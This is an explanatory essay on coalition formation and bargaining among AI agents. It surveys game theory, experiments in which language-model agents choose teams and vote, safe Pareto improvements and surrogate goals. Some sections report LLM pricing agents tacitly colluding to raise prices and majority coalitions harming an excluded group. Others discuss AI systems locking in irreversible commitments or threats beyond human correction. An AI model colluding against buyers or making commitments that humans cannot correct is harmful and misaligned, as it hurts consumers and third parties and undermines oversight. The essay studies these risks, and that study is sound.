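Ten agents can divide themselves into groups in 115,975 ways, from one team of ten to ten agents working alone. An agent choosing partners may have to consider all of these groupings and what it would gain from each, whereas an agent bargaining over a price needs to consider only its opponent.

### Searching for the best grouping

Coalition structure generation is the search for the way of dividing agents into teams that gives the highest total worth. In a superadditive game like that of the three labs, a single team of everyone is always best. But larger teams need more messages and planning, so adding a member can lower the total worth. Finding the best division then requires comparing different groupings, and their number grows extremely fast with the number of agents. Twenty agents can be divided into teams in about 52 trillion ways.

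*Anytime Coalition Structure Generation with Worst Case Guarantees* (Sandholm, Larson and colleagues, 1998) shows how many ways of dividing agents into coalitions a search must check before it can guarantee the quality of its result. For ten agents, the method checks the single coalition of all ten and every split into two coalitions, 512 groupings in all. If no coalition has a negative worth, the best of the 512 is worth at least a tenth as much as the best possible grouping.

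The guarantee holds because every coalition appears in one of the 512 groupings searched, either as the full team or as one side of a two-way split. The best grouping found is therefore worth at least as much as the most valuable single coalition. The best possible grouping contains at most ten coalitions, each worth no more than that single coalition, so it is worth at most ten times the best grouping found. In the worst case, each agent earns 1 alone and every larger team earns nothing. Ten agents working alone would earn 10 in total, but the best grouping the search finds separates one agent from the other nine and earns 1.

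Checking one more grouping, with all ten agents alone, raises the guarantee from a tenth to a fifth of the best grouping's value. In the remaining worst case, the best grouping consists of five valuable pairs, and no grouping checked contains more than one of them. No other method can guarantee anything after checking 512 groupings or fewer, because it would miss at least one coalition, which could be worth more than all the rest. The number of groupings to check doubles with each extra agent, reaching 524,288 for 20 agents.

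A shortcut without such a guarantee can still do well. *Dynamic Coalition Formation and Communication Pricing in Skill-Based Agentic AI Systems* (Eslami, 2026) proposes a router that keeps adding whichever agent contributes most and stops when the next one would cost more than it adds. In a simulation with eight invented agents, the router used about two on average and achieved 99.5% of the best possible value, compared with 38.8% when all eight were used. The router's result fell as low as 66% when agents complemented one another or when its estimates were poor. Because it adds one agent at a time, it can leave out a coder and a tester that are useful only together.

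### A grouping that the agents will keep

Eslami's router assigns agents to a team without giving them a choice. Self-interested agents might refuse, and they might also search dishonestly if asked to help find the best grouping. Sandholm and colleagues expected each agent to look for groupings that benefited it rather than those with the highest total value. They proposed giving each agent part of the search and having a randomly chosen agent repeat another's part. If the checker finds a better grouping than the other agent reported, it collects a fine from that agent. If the fine is large enough, agents nearly always search honestly and rarely need to check.

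Even an honest search can find a grouping that falls apart. Suppose the three labs from the earlier example always split a group's surplus equally:

| Grouping | A | B | C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three together | 8.33 | 5.33 | 3.33 | 17 |
| A and B together, C alone | 8.5 | 5.5 | 1 | 15 |

Because the split is fixed, each lab only has to decide which labs it wants to work with. This makes the example a hedonic game, in which players care only about who is in their own group. A grouping is Nash-stable if no player would rather join another group or work alone while everyone else stays put.

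The group of all three labs is Nash-stable because each lab would earn less alone. But A and B would both gain by leaving together, and Nash stability covers only moves by one lab at a time. The second grouping, with A and B together and C alone, isn't Nash-stable because C would gain by joining them. A and B would lose by admitting C, but Nash stability doesn't require their consent. The second grouping is in the core, since no set of labs could do better by forming a new group. Unless the labs change how they split the money, they can't have both the highest total and a grouping that no pair would break up.

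### Six language models choosing teams

Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *Coalition Formation in LLM Agent Networks*, tested whether language models settle into Nash-stable groups. They used six agents, two each running on GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3, all models from 2024. Each agent had scores from 0 to 1 for mathematics, facts and logic. A group's strength in a subject was its best member's score, and the worth of a group with *k* members was

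*average strength across the three subjects − 0.15k^1.3*.

The second term represents the cost of coordination. The rules required members to split their coalition's worth equally, so the agents chose groups but did not bargain over shares.

In each episode, the agents faced one question from a set of 200. Every round, they saw the current groups and said whether they wanted to move, and one agent could move. The episode ended when nobody wanted to move or after 30 rounds. Guo and colleagues ran 400 episodes with each of six methods.

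| How the groups formed | Nash-stable at the end |
|---|---|
| At random | 28.3% |
| Agents answered a direct question | 41.8% |
| Each agent took the highest immediate share | 52.1% |
| Agents reasoned step by step | 58.4% |
| Majority vote over several lines of reasoning | 62.7% |
| Coalition-of-Thought prompt | 73.2% |

With Guo and colleagues' Coalition-of-Thought prompt, an agent lists each member's abilities, looks for gaps and overlaps, estimates the group's performance and the effort of coordinating, and then states a preference. Removing the search for gaps and overlaps lowered the stability rate the most, by 7.8 percentage points. Even with the full prompt, the rate fell from 82.3% with four agents to 57.2% with ten.

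These rates measure how often the agents said they were content, not whether they had a better option. To check stability, Guo and colleagues asked each agent whether it would rather be elsewhere. Under their formula, an agent gets between 0.51 and 0.57 working alone but less than 0.20 in any pair, so the only Nash-stable grouping is all six agents working alone. Yet with the best prompt the average group had about two members, so many agents were content with much less than they could have had. They may have noticed a benefit that the formula understates, since teams drawn from all three models answered 81% of questions correctly, compared with at most 76% when all the agents ran on the same model.

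Guo and colleagues also prove two guarantees, but neither is very informative about these agents. One is that the agents will reach a stable grouping if they can reliably tell better groups from worse ones. That guarantee holds only if an agent's margin of error is below about 0.04, and the three models' margins were between 0.14 and 0.22.

That guarantee also requires every move that benefits the mover to raise the total. Guo and colleagues give an example where this condition fails. A strong agent earns 0.85 alone and a weak one earns 0.25, but together they earn only 0.63, or about 0.32 each. The weak agent gains by joining the strong one, and the strong one then gains by leaving, so neither grouping is Nash-stable. If joining required the strong agent's consent, they would stay apart.

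The other guarantee is a minimum probability of stability, which Guo and colleagues put at 35%. Their calculation includes a factor of 0.90 that they measured in the experiment. If that factor is replaced with 0.38, the value their theory supports, the minimum falls to about 14%. In the same calculation, an agent with consistent preferences makes the grouping more stable even if it always prefers the wrong group, so a high rate of stability is weak evidence that agents choose partners well.

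### Choosing partners and pay together

Some earlier agents bargained over shares of a prize. *Negotiating Team Formation Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Bachrach, Everett and colleagues, 2020) describes five agents that learned to do this by trial and error over 500,000 games. The agents had different weights, and a team needed a combined weight of 15 to win the prize. A randomly chosen agent proposed a team and a division of the prize, and everyone it invited had to accept. If anyone refused, either another agent made a proposal or the talks ended and no one received anything.

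The agents' average winnings were close to the Shapley value, which in this game is the Shapley–Shubik measure of voting power. But when some agents were much more powerful than others, they split the prize more equally than the Shapley value predicts. They did so even when Bachrach and colleagues gave them everyone's Shapley values, so they weren't simply unaware of their power. A learned agent still bargained well, winning 20.3% of the prize on average, compared with 18.5% for a programmed bot that took its place and aimed for shares in proportion to the Shapley value.

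In another version, the agents had to walk to a meeting place before forming a team. The heaviest agent's share dropped sharply if it started far away, because the others had time to agree without it. Each coalition's worth stayed the same, so a calculation from *v(S)* alone would not have shown this drop.

In *Shapley-Coop*, Hua, Chen and colleagues (2025) tried to make language-model agents use the Shapley value directly. Before acting, an agent considers whether its plan would help or harm the others and proposes a payment. After the task, the agents estimate their contributions and negotiate a final division. In the main illustration, one agent loses 1 if it pulls a lever that lets another go through a door and collect 10. Neither can earn anything alone, but together they gain 9. The Shapley value gives each of them 4.5, so the agent at the door pays the other 5.5. An equal split and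 the Nash bargaining solution give the same answer, so this case can't show whether agents are rewarding contributions or just splitting the gain in half.

The formula in *Shapley-Coop* for dividing credit after a task uses only what an agent adds to the full group. It therefore doesn't give the Shapley value, which averages what the agent adds to every possible group. For the three labs, the formula would give claims of 11 for A, 7 for B and 3 for C, which total 21, although the labs earn only 17. Each agent must also estimate what the others would have earned without it. Nobody observes that amount, and a low estimate increases the agent's own claim.

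Hua and colleagues report that their method improved cooperation in a fighting game and a simulated software company. This is plausible even with the wrong formula, since proposing a payment and giving a reason for it may help agents reach a deal. But improved cooperation is not evidence that the method divided credit by the Shapley value.

### Majority votes and vetoes

A voting rule determines how many parties a proposer has to satisfy. In *Vetoes and missed agreements in language-model bargaining*, Ali (2026) had copies of one model represent three groups, each told to get the most for its own group. One representative proposed a plan, all three voted, and every group got a fallback payoff if the plan failed. In games where the groups' interests conflicted, GPT-4.1 representatives passed 15 of 24 plans under majority rule, and each left one group worse off than its fallback. Under unanimity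 they passed only 2 of 24, but both made all three groups better off.

Ali then used a different model, Qwen3-Next-80B, to see why unanimity so often ended in failure. Before the proposer made its offer, the representative whose group could lose was allowed to request a plan. One game had these payoffs:

| Plan | Proposer | Representative making the request | Third representative |
|---|---|---|---|
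| Requested | 51 | 58 | 60 |
| Offered | 77 | 33 | 71 |
| Another compromise | 57 | 47 | 50 |
| Fallback | 41 | 42 | 42 |

The second representative vetoed the offer, which left the proposer with 41. The other compromise would have given the proposer 57 and benefited all three groups. The same thing happened in most of the 60 games. The representative at risk always asked for a plan that would help everyone, but the proposer put such a plan to a vote only six times.

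When Ali showed the proposer how many groups each plan would benefit, the number of offers that helped everyone rose sharply to 31. Choosing at random would have done about as well, because two of the four plans in every game helped everyone. The voters were much more reliable. They approved all 37 offers that helped everyone, and the representative whose group would have been harmed vetoed each of the 83 harmful offers.

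The parties couldn't transfer points to one another, so the proposer had no way to make its favourite plan acceptable. With transfers, it could have offered that plan and given the second representative 12 points. The payoffs would then have been 65, 45 and 71, all above the fallback. The proposer also had only one chance. In *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough* (2026), the same agents negotiate repeatedly and vote after every proposal, so a proposer can at least learn from a failed offer what others will reject.

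### Alliances against a third player

GPT-4.1's majority coalitions harmed the group they left out, and in some games harming an outsider is the whole purpose of an alliance. *Learning to Resolve Alliance Dilemmas in Many-Player Zero-Sum Games* (Hughes, Leibo and colleagues, 2020) studies games in which one player can gain only what the others lose. In one, three players start with five chips each. On each turn, a player gives one of its chips to another player or throws it away. Whoever has the most chips at the end wins a prize of 1, and tied winners share it.

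In one three-player game, players can throw their chips away or give them to each other. If everyone throws their chips away, each gets a third of the prize. If two players give their chips to each other, they get half each and the third gets nothing, but either of them would do better by accepting its partner's chips and giving none back. Agents that learned independently soon stopped giving and settled for a three-way tie. One agent did learn to give when its partner was a bot that copied its actions, so the agents could use an alliance but couldn't build the trust it needed.

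Binding contracts solved the problem by letting two of the three agents promise each other specific moves, which the game then enforced. The two agents consistently tied for first and left out the third. Hughes and colleagues also tried contracts that the agents could break for a penalty, but these worked only once the researchers forced the agents to sign some contracts during training. Otherwise, the agents would have learned never to sign, because early in training they behaved almost at random and kept breaking their promises.

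### High prices without an agreement

Sellers can harm buyers without promising one another anything. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2025) had language-model agents set prices for competing sellers. The agents saw their own sales and profits and, in most versions, their rivals' past prices, but they couldn't send messages and weren't told how demand worked. Most ran on a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1. Each market ran until prices had stayed close together for 100 rounds, up to a limit of 1,000 rounds.

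Standard theory explains when a seller will keep its price high. Suppose it earns 10 a round while both sellers keep prices high, 14 in a round when it undercuts its rival, and 6 a round once the rival has responded. It keeps its price high if it values the next round's profit at no less than

*(14 − 10)/(14 − 6)* = 0.5

times this round's. If the rival notices undercutting only half the time, the requirement rises to 0.67. High prices should therefore be harder to sustain when one seller is impatient or can't see what the other charges.

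The experimental results in the table match this. The competitive prices for three or more sellers come from applying the paper's demand formula to markets of that size.

| Sellers | Average price | Competitive price | Increase | Prices settled? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two patient agents | $1.80 | $1.47 | 22% | Yes |
| Two impatient agents | $1.47 | $1.47 | 0% | Yes |
| One patient, one impatient | $1.62 | $1.47 | 10% | Yes |
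| Only one sees its rival's past prices | $1.58 | $1.47 | 7% | Yes |
| Language model and a simpler learning algorithm | $1.51–1.58 | $1.47 | 2–8% | No |
| Larger and smaller language model | $1.78 | $1.47 | 21% | Yes |
| Three patient agents | $2.00 | $1.37 | 46% | Yes |
| Four patient agents | $1.63 | $1.33 | 23% | Yes |
| Five patient agents | $1.51 | $1.31 | 15% | No |

Differences in patience and information weakened the coordination but didn't end it. Pairing a language model with a different kind of algorithm, Q-learning, kept prices from settling. A difference in model size had almost no effect on the final price, although the sellers took more than twice as long to reach it. The larger model tended to set the price and the smaller one followed.

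Adding sellers seems to have helped buyers less than Keppo and colleagues suggest. They compare every market with the competitive price for two sellers, $1.47, which puts prices 36% above that baseline with three sellers, 11% with four and 3% with five. But the competitive price falls as sellers enter, so the increases are larger. With three sellers, the agents reached $2.00, which is what a single company that owned all three would charge, according to the formula that gives the competitive price. With five, prices never settled, but the lowest price in the last round still averaged 15% above the competitive price for five sellers.

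Keppo and colleagues repeated some of the tests with GPT-5-mini, a more capable model, and got broadly similar results. Telling the agents to avoid collusion changed their behaviour, so a firm has some control over what its agent does. The researchers ran only ten markets of each kind, and real sellers usually differ in several ways at once.

This coordination is tacit, meaning each seller keeps its price high only because it expects the others to do the same. The pricing agents could not decide who belongs, divide the profits or pay a reluctant seller to join, as a negotiated cartel could. An impatient seller had an incentive to undercut, and the patient one had no way to compensate it for holding back. The theory of repeated games therefore fits these agents better than a calculation of *v(S)*, which assumes that members can make binding agreements.

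The difference also affects how outsiders might detect the harm. *Dynamic Coalition Structure Detection in Natural Language-based Interactions* (Kulkarni, Liu and colleagues, 2025) presents a way to detect alliances in Diplomacy, a board game in which players negotiate in private and can break their promises. The method looks for possible deals in the players' messages, then estimates each deal's value to both sides and how likely they are to keep it. A regulator might use a similar method on agents that negotiate, but pricing agents that never communicate leave no messages to read. For those, the regulator would have to examine the prices, and the data and instructions that each seller gives its agent.

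## Why capable agents can fail to agree

Many of the bargaining errors in the experiments with AI agents became rarer with better models. But two agents that make no errors can still miss a deal that would benefit both. Each may know something the other can't check, each may have committed to a demand before learning the other's, or they may follow different standards of fairness.

### A worthwhile trade that no procedure can guarantee

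Suppose a seller and a buyer each value an item at some number between 0 and 1, with every number equally likely. The two values are independent, and each party knows only its own. They should trade whenever the buyer's value is higher, which happens half the time. Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, proved that no bargaining procedure can guarantee that they trade in all of these cases if either party may refuse to take part and no outsider subsidises the trade.

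Each party can gain by misstating its value. Suppose a mediator asks both parties for their values and sets the price halfway between them. If the seller is honest, a buyer with a value of 0.8 can expect to gain 0.16 by being honest and 0.21 by claiming 0.53. The lie lowers the price, but it also prevents every trade with a seller whose value lies between 0.53 and 0.8.

More elaborate haggling doesn't avoid the problem. For any procedure in which both parties play their best strategies, there is an equivalent one in which a mediator asks for their values and both do best by answering honestly (the revelation principle). So it is enough to work out how much honest parties must earn. A buyer's expected gain must rise with its value at a rate equal to its chance of trading; otherwise the buyer would do better by claiming a slightly different value. If the parties trade whenever they should,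 a buyer with value *v* trades with probability *v*, so it must expect to gain at least *v²/2*. That minimum averages 1/6 across buyers, and sellers need another 1/6, but the trades create only 1/6 in total.

| Rule | Chance of a trade | Average gain created | Average gain that honesty requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trade whenever the buyer's value is higher | 50% | 0.167 | 0.333 |
| Trade only if the buyer's value is higher by at least 1/4 | 28% | 0.141 | 0.141 |

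The second rule is the best feasible one. It captures 84% of the possible gain while making only 56% of the worthwhile trades, because the trades it misses are the least valuable. An outsider could subsidize the missing trades, but the subsidy would have to average 1/6, as much as all the trades are worth.

A simple procedure does as well as this best rule. Both parties name a price at the same moment, and if the buyer's is higher, they trade at the average of the two. In one equilibrium, the seller asks for two-thirds of its value plus 1/4, and the buyer bids two-thirds of its value plus 1/12. A seller with a value of 0.5 then asks for 0.58 and a buyer with a value of 0.7 bids 0.55, so they don't trade and miss a gain of 0.2, although neither has miscalculated.

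Better reasoning doesn't always help traders capture more of the possible gain. Crawford (2015), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Level-k Bilateral Trading*, considers naive traders who treat the other side's offers as random. They trade only when the gap between the buyer's and seller's values is at least 1/2, and they capture a quarter of the possible gain. Traders who think one step further expect naive opponents and bid less aggressively, and a pair of them earns more than a pair of fully rational traders.

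The theorem doesn't cover every negotiation. If everyone knows that the seller's value is below 0.4 and the buyer's is above 0.6, a fixed price of 0.5 always works. Myerson and Satterthwaite also give a case in which the seller's value is either 1 or 4, the buyer's is either 0 or 3, and a price of 2 produces every worthwhile trade. Such exceptions may help explain why Liang and Xu's agents captured nearly all of the surplus, since their buyers had only two possible levels of demand and their sellers had no private information. Labs negotiating a slowdown are closer to the theorem's case, because each has its own estimate of what it would get from a race and none can be sure that an agreement would benefit everyone.

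### Races to commit

Even agents with full information can fail to agree if they commit to incompatible demands. In Nash's demand game over a sum of 10, both parties get nothing if their demands total more than 10. If one party binds itself to demanding 7 and the other sees this before choosing, the other does best to demand 3. But if both bind themselves to 7 before seeing the other's choice, both get nothing.

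Suppose two parties are splitting 10 units, and each must demand either 7 or 3 without seeing the other's choice. If both demand 7, they get nothing. In the equilibrium where they behave alike, each demands 7 with probability 4/7. Both therefore demand 7 about 33% of the time, and they average only 3 each, although they could have had 5.

Kokotajlo (2019), in *The Commitment Races problem*, argues that AI systems may race to make commitments before others do. An agent that cares only about consequences will give in to a commitment it has learned of, since resisting would make things worse. It will also exploit other agents that give in. They would all do better if everyone learned and thought before committing, but each gains by committing sooner, when it knows less.

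Kokotajlo argues that the pressure to commit early may lead an agent to do so before it is capable enough to foresee the disaster. People seldom carry out ruinous threats, but an AI system might, because it might bind itself permanently by changing its own code and may have less of a reputation to protect. Kokotajlo is not certain that the problem is serious, and no experiment supports the argument. It is strongest for a few powerful systems that meet rarely and can make irreversible commitments.

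Companies could make such commitments more common by handing decisions to AI agents. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) points out that some commitments are believable only if no human can step in, which gives people a reason to delegate. A mistaken commitment would then be harder to correct, and it could trigger others across a network of agents.

### Two fair agents with incompatible demands

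Labs P and Q plan to share a computing cluster and can't pay each other. They can fail to agree even if neither is keeping secrets and they aren't in a race. Suppose P's agent insists on the Kalai-Smorodinsky division, which gives P 6.67, and Q's agent insists on the Nash division, which gives Q 8. If P gets 6.67, Q can get at most 5.33, so they reach no deal and both get zero.

| | Q asks for 8 (Nash) | Q asks for 5.33 (Kalai-Smorodinsky) |
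|---|---|---|
| P asks for 6.67 (Kalai-Smorodinsky) | 0, 0 | 6.67, 5.33 |
| P asks for 5 (Nash) | 5, 8 | 5, 5.33 |

Each agent asks only for what its own impartial rule would give it. More intelligence wouldn't show either agent that its rule is wrong. Either agent could accept the other's rule and get more than zero, but an agent known for doing so would keep getting the worse division. Kokotajlo uses the same two rules to describe how a war might start. In the example, two AI systems each resolve to punish anyone who demands more than a fair share, and discover too late that they define fairness differently.

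*Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2021) shows this kind of failure in learning agents. In its simplest game, two players gain 4 and 1 if both choose B, 2 each if both choose S, and nothing if their choices differ. Choosing B gives the highest total, while choosing S gives the worse-off player the most. If the players toss a coin to decide which option they both choose, their average payoffs are 3 and 1.5, which have the highest product.

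In a more complex game, two agents moved around a grid collecting coins. They could collect some coins only together, which gave one agent more than the other, and each could collect others alone. Stastny and colleagues trained some agents with a rule to maximise the pair's total gain, which meant collecting only the joint coins. Other agents had a rule that penalised inequality, so the agent that gained less could sometimes take a coin of its own. Agents punished their partners if they detected cheating. The researchers then paired agents that had trained separately. A score of 1 is the best possible result under at least one of the rules, and 0 is complete failure.

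| First agent's rule | Partner seeks the highest total | Partner penalises inequality | Partner accepts either rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seeks the highest total | 0.82 | 0.12 | 0.69 |
| Penalises inequality | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Accepts either rule | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.91 |

Only one of the two mismatched pairings failed badly, probably because each agent in it had the rule that favoured itself, so one took coins it considered its due and the other punished it. In the other mismatched pairing, each agent's rule favoured its partner, as when P asks for only 5 and Q for only 5.33. Different standards of fairness are therefore most dangerous when each side holds the one that favours it, which is likely to happen when companies choose standards for their own agents.

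Agents that accepted either rule checked whether a partner was following the other rule before punishing it, and could then switch to that rule. This flexibility prevented most of the failures, but a flexible agent paired with a stubborn one ends up following the stubborn one's rule, so each developer would prefer the other's agent to be the flexible one. The agents also knew each other's rewards and chose from a short list of rules that the researchers had written, and real negotiators would have neither advantage.

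### Proof instead of claims

If both parties can prove their values, the first problem disappears. A seller with a value of 0.5 and a buyer with a value of 0.7 can trade at 0.6. The parties may volunteer the proof. A seller with a value of 0.9 gains by proving it, because that justifies a high price. Once such sellers do so, buyers infer a lower value from silence, so sellers at 0.8 gain by proving theirs, and the same reasoning then applies to sellers with lower values.

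Disclosure works only if evidence can establish the value and the other side knows that the evidence exists. A company can show an auditor its costs or a written offer from another buyer, but it can't prove how likely it is to win a technological race. Disclosure also doesn't help P and Q, which already know each other's payoffs.

### Commitments that depend on the other side's program

An agent can avoid some clashes by making its commitment conditional. *A high-level model of AI bargaining*, by DiGiovanni of the Center on Long-Term Risk, describes two AI agents, Alice and Bob, bargaining over a resource. Each settles on a program that decides what to demand and what to do if the talks fail, and the program can take the other agent's program into account. Alice's program might demand everything if it can prove that Bob's would give in, and otherwise fight rather than accept less than 50%.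 Two agents with this program could split the resource in half, but Alice would fight Bob if he had irrevocably demanded 70%.

The real bargaining in this model happens before each agent knows which program the other has chosen. Until then, an agent can bind itself to part of a program, such as never accepting less than half, and leave the rest open while it learns more. It can also spend time thinking or building better ways to make commitments, or stop receiving news of the other's commitments. If Alice stops receiving news and Bob knows she won't hear of a high demand in time to give way, he gains nothing by committing to one. But Bob might cut himself off for the same reason, and they could then commit to incompatible demands.

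DiGiovanni doesn't assume that the agents will reach an equilibrium or have accurate beliefs about each other. This suits systems that may meet only once, but it makes the model more useful for identifying what could go wrong than for estimating how often it will. The model assumes that every commitment is fully credible, that neither agent has private information and that there are only two agents, so reputation plays no explicit part. DiGiovanni expects that adding private information and imperfect credibility wouldn't change which remedies are most promising.

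Commitments could also be less absolute. A reader's comment on *A high-level model of AI bargaining* suggests that a party whose demand isn't met should destroy only part of what the other takes, in proportion to the shortfall. In the commenter's example, two parties that each insist on 51% end up with 47% each. By the same formula, demands of 60% leave each party with 20%, and demands of two-thirds leave both with nothing. Limited penalties therefore help only when the demands are nearly compatible. *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* originally made a bolder claim about artificial superintelligence (ASI). In April 2025 its author reported a potentially fatal flaw in the argument and fell back on the view that such penalties can keep a small overlap in demands from becoming a disaster.

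*Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024) proposes that programs renegotiate when their first demands would waste value. Suppose the programs of labs P and Q both contain a clause under which, if their demands clash, each lab takes what the other's rule would have given it. The labs then get 5 and 5.33 instead of nothing.

Such a clause can backfire. P now gets 5 from a clash, the same as it would get by accepting Q's rule, so it loses nothing by always asking for 6.67. Q can reason the same way about asking for 8. If P would have given way without the clause, the clause reduces Q's payoff from 8 to 5.33. A reliable improvement must therefore leave the parties with the same reasons to insist or give way as before.

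### Safe Pareto improvements

A safe Pareto improvement is a change in how the parties bargain that leaves neither worse off than under the original negotiation, however that would have gone. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, illustrate this with the game of Chicken, in which two drivers heading towards each other can each dare or swerve. The first driver's payoff is listed first, and the arrows point from the original payoffs to the improved ones.

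| | Second driver dares | Second driver swerves |
|---|---|---|
| First driver dares | −9, −9 → −2, −2 | 5, 1 → 5, 3 |
| First driver swerves | 1, 5 → 3, 5 | 3, 3 → 4, 4 |

The second driver can also concede, which gives the first driver 8 and the second 0. The second driver would never choose this on its own, because swerving always gives it more, but 8 is the highest total the two can earn. The drivers therefore sign a binding contract, and then each writes down "dare" or "swerve". The contract turns the two words into actions and payments. If the first driver writes "dare" and the second writes "swerve", the second concedes and the first pays it 3.

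Every new payoff is half the old one plus 2.5, so the drivers' incentives stay the same. In both versions, daring is worthwhile only if the other driver dares less than one time in six. If the contract had made a double dare harmless, both drivers would have dared more often. In the improved version, a double dare still gives each driver −2, which the contract produces by drawing lots between a real collision and both swerving.

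The drivers can both accept the new game even if they disagree about who would have won the old one. If each expects to dare while the other swerves, each expects 5, and no fixed settlement can satisfy both because the total is at most 8. The new game is still at least as good for both, whatever they expect, provided that they would play it just as they would have played the old one and that something enforces the contract.

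The method also works only if there are outcomes to improve. The Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky agreements open to P and Q are both already efficient, so an improvement can't change them. When one formula of the "half plus 2.5" kind adjusts all the payoffs, fixing two of them fixes the rest, so a clash would still give both labs zero. Sauerberg and Oesterheld show that payments between the parties make improvements possible in many more games. If an outsider can pay or charge the parties depending on the result, somewhat like an insurer, an improvement exists in almost any game where the total payoff can vary.

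### Redirecting a threat

The idea grew out of surrogate goals. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, the computer scientist Caspar Oesterheld proposed them in unpublished work in 2016, and Tobias Baumann coined the term the following year. In an example from Baumann's *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats* (2017), Alice adopts the goal of preventing anyone from making a certain harmless sphere, so that Bob will threaten to make the sphere rather than to do her real harm.

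Suppose Bob demands 4 and threatens to do something that would cost Alice 10 and himself 1. Alice's AI agent pays 90% of the time, and Bob carries out the threat whenever it refuses. Alice then expects to lose 0.9 × 4 + 0.1 × 10 = 4.6, and Bob expects to gain 3.5. Now suppose the agent also treats the making of the sphere as a loss of 10, and the sphere costs Bob slightly less than 1 to make. Bob threatens to make the sphere instead, the agent pays as often as before, and Bob expects to gain slightly more than 3.5. Alice expects to lose only 3.6, because making the sphere does her no harm. The surrogate goal protects her from the harm of carried-out threats, but she still loses what her agent pays to Bob.

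Bob has to believe that the agent will give in to prevent the sphere. Once he threatens the sphere instead of real harm, Alice would like to override her agent, since she loses nothing by refusing. If Bob expects that, he will go back to threatening real harm. Alice therefore needs a commitment that Bob can check and she can't reverse. DiGiovanni suggests developers might train a surrogate goal into a model and use interpretability tools, which examine a model's internal workings, to show it is there. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (2025) explores safe Pareto improvements based on commitments that others can verify afterwards, which should be easier than proving in advance what an agent will do.

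The two threats must also be about equally attractive to Bob. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals* identifies one obstacle to this: the threatener may have private information about what a threat would cost to carry out. If the real harm would cost Bob 40, he expects to lose 0.4 by threatening it, so he leaves Alice alone. But if the sphere would cost him only 1, a threat becomes worthwhile, and Alice loses 3.6 she would otherwise have kept.

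### Choosing among improvements

Parties may disagree about which improvement to adopt. In the game of Chicken, a different contract would add 2 to the first driver's payoff in every outcome and leave the second driver's unchanged, and another would do the reverse. Both are safe Pareto improvements, so the drivers have to bargain over which contract to adopt, and all three causes of failure can recur.

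The new dispute over which contract to choose is less dangerous than the old one, because drivers who can't agree play the original game. When threats are very destructive, nearly any improvement that removes most of the damage is worth far more than the difference between versions. But a party that accepts only the best version could still block them all.

According to *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (DiGiovanni 2026), safe Pareto improvements are attractive mainly because they don't shift bargaining power or require agreement on what is fair. DiGiovanni also warns that AI systems, or the people in charge of them, could lock in commitments that rule out such improvements. The work is still at an early stage. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Summer Update 2026* (2026) describes a February workshop on what AI companies could do to make these improvements more likely. Participants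 stressed the need to clarify the concepts and to test models for plainly bad bargaining behaviour.

### Whether developers should agree first

Torges argues in the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict* that developers may have to solve this problem before they deploy their systems. Systems that do what their developers want can still come into conflict, just as the American and Soviet governments came close to nuclear war in the Cuban Missile Crisis although both wanted to avoid it. More intelligent agents can still fail to agree if they disagree about fairness, because they need a rule for choosing between their standards of fairness, and each such rule will favour one of them.

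Developers have an advantage because they know less about who would gain. Suppose two developers must choose a standard for their agents, and each thinks its agent is equally likely to be in P's position or Q's. The Nash rule gives an average of 6.5 and the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule an average of 6, so both developers prefer the Nash rule. If one of them becomes more than about 62% sure that its agent will be in P's position, it prefers the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule, and the dispute returns. It is therefore best to agree early, although developers then have the least reason to think the problem is urgent.

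Developers could agree on compatible training methods or bargaining rules, or build a single system together. Compatible rules would largely enforce themselves, since a developer that switched to a different rule would risk a clash that hurt it too. That makes such an agreement easier to keep than an agreement to slow down, which each lab gains by breaking. Torges thinks a joint system would be safer but expects compatible rules to be cheaper for developers. They might not reach either agreement, even if both understand the danger. If one developer is clearly ahead, the other can adapt to its standard, but in a close race each may commit to its choice before seeing the other's.

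### Repeated dealings, norms and third parties

Developers might not need a formal agreement. If early systems bargain badly with one another, their developers will see deals fail and can adjust the next versions. Torges accepts that norms could emerge this way, provided AI develops gradually enough and the first failures aren't catastrophic.

Repetition also gives each side a reason to hold out. If one failed deal would persuade P to accept Q's rule from then on, Q would recover its loss of 5.33 within two later deals. If Q gave way instead, P could recover its loss of 5 within three. Both might therefore refuse, each hoping the other will give way. Ellingsen and Miettinen (2014) analyse such a standoff in *Tough negotiations*, where the parties' commitments wear off at random. The parties start with incompatible offers and agree once one commitment lapses, so the clash delays agreement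 but does not prevent it. The terms are more equal when commitments lapse sooner. A company could give its agent demands that expire in the same way, but a demand fixed by a permanent change to the agent's code would not lapse.

A common norm may already exist for simple cases, since both people and AI agents tend towards equal splits. Two agents dividing money can use that norm without discussing it. The norm helps P and Q less, because they could equalise either their gains or the fractions of their best possible gains, and these methods give different divisions. Torges cites evidence that people's norms vary too. In experiments where Western students proposed how to divide a sum of money, their average offers to the other person were mostly between 42% and 48%. In fifteen small-scale societies, the averages ranged from 25% to 57%.

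A third party could supply the missing standard. One company might sell a bargaining module so good that every developer installs it, or an outside body might run tournaments in which agents from different labs bargain with each other before deployment. Torges also considers requiring developers to test each new system against existing ones. Later developers would then adapt to whichever system came first, but a lab that expected this would have another reason to hurry.
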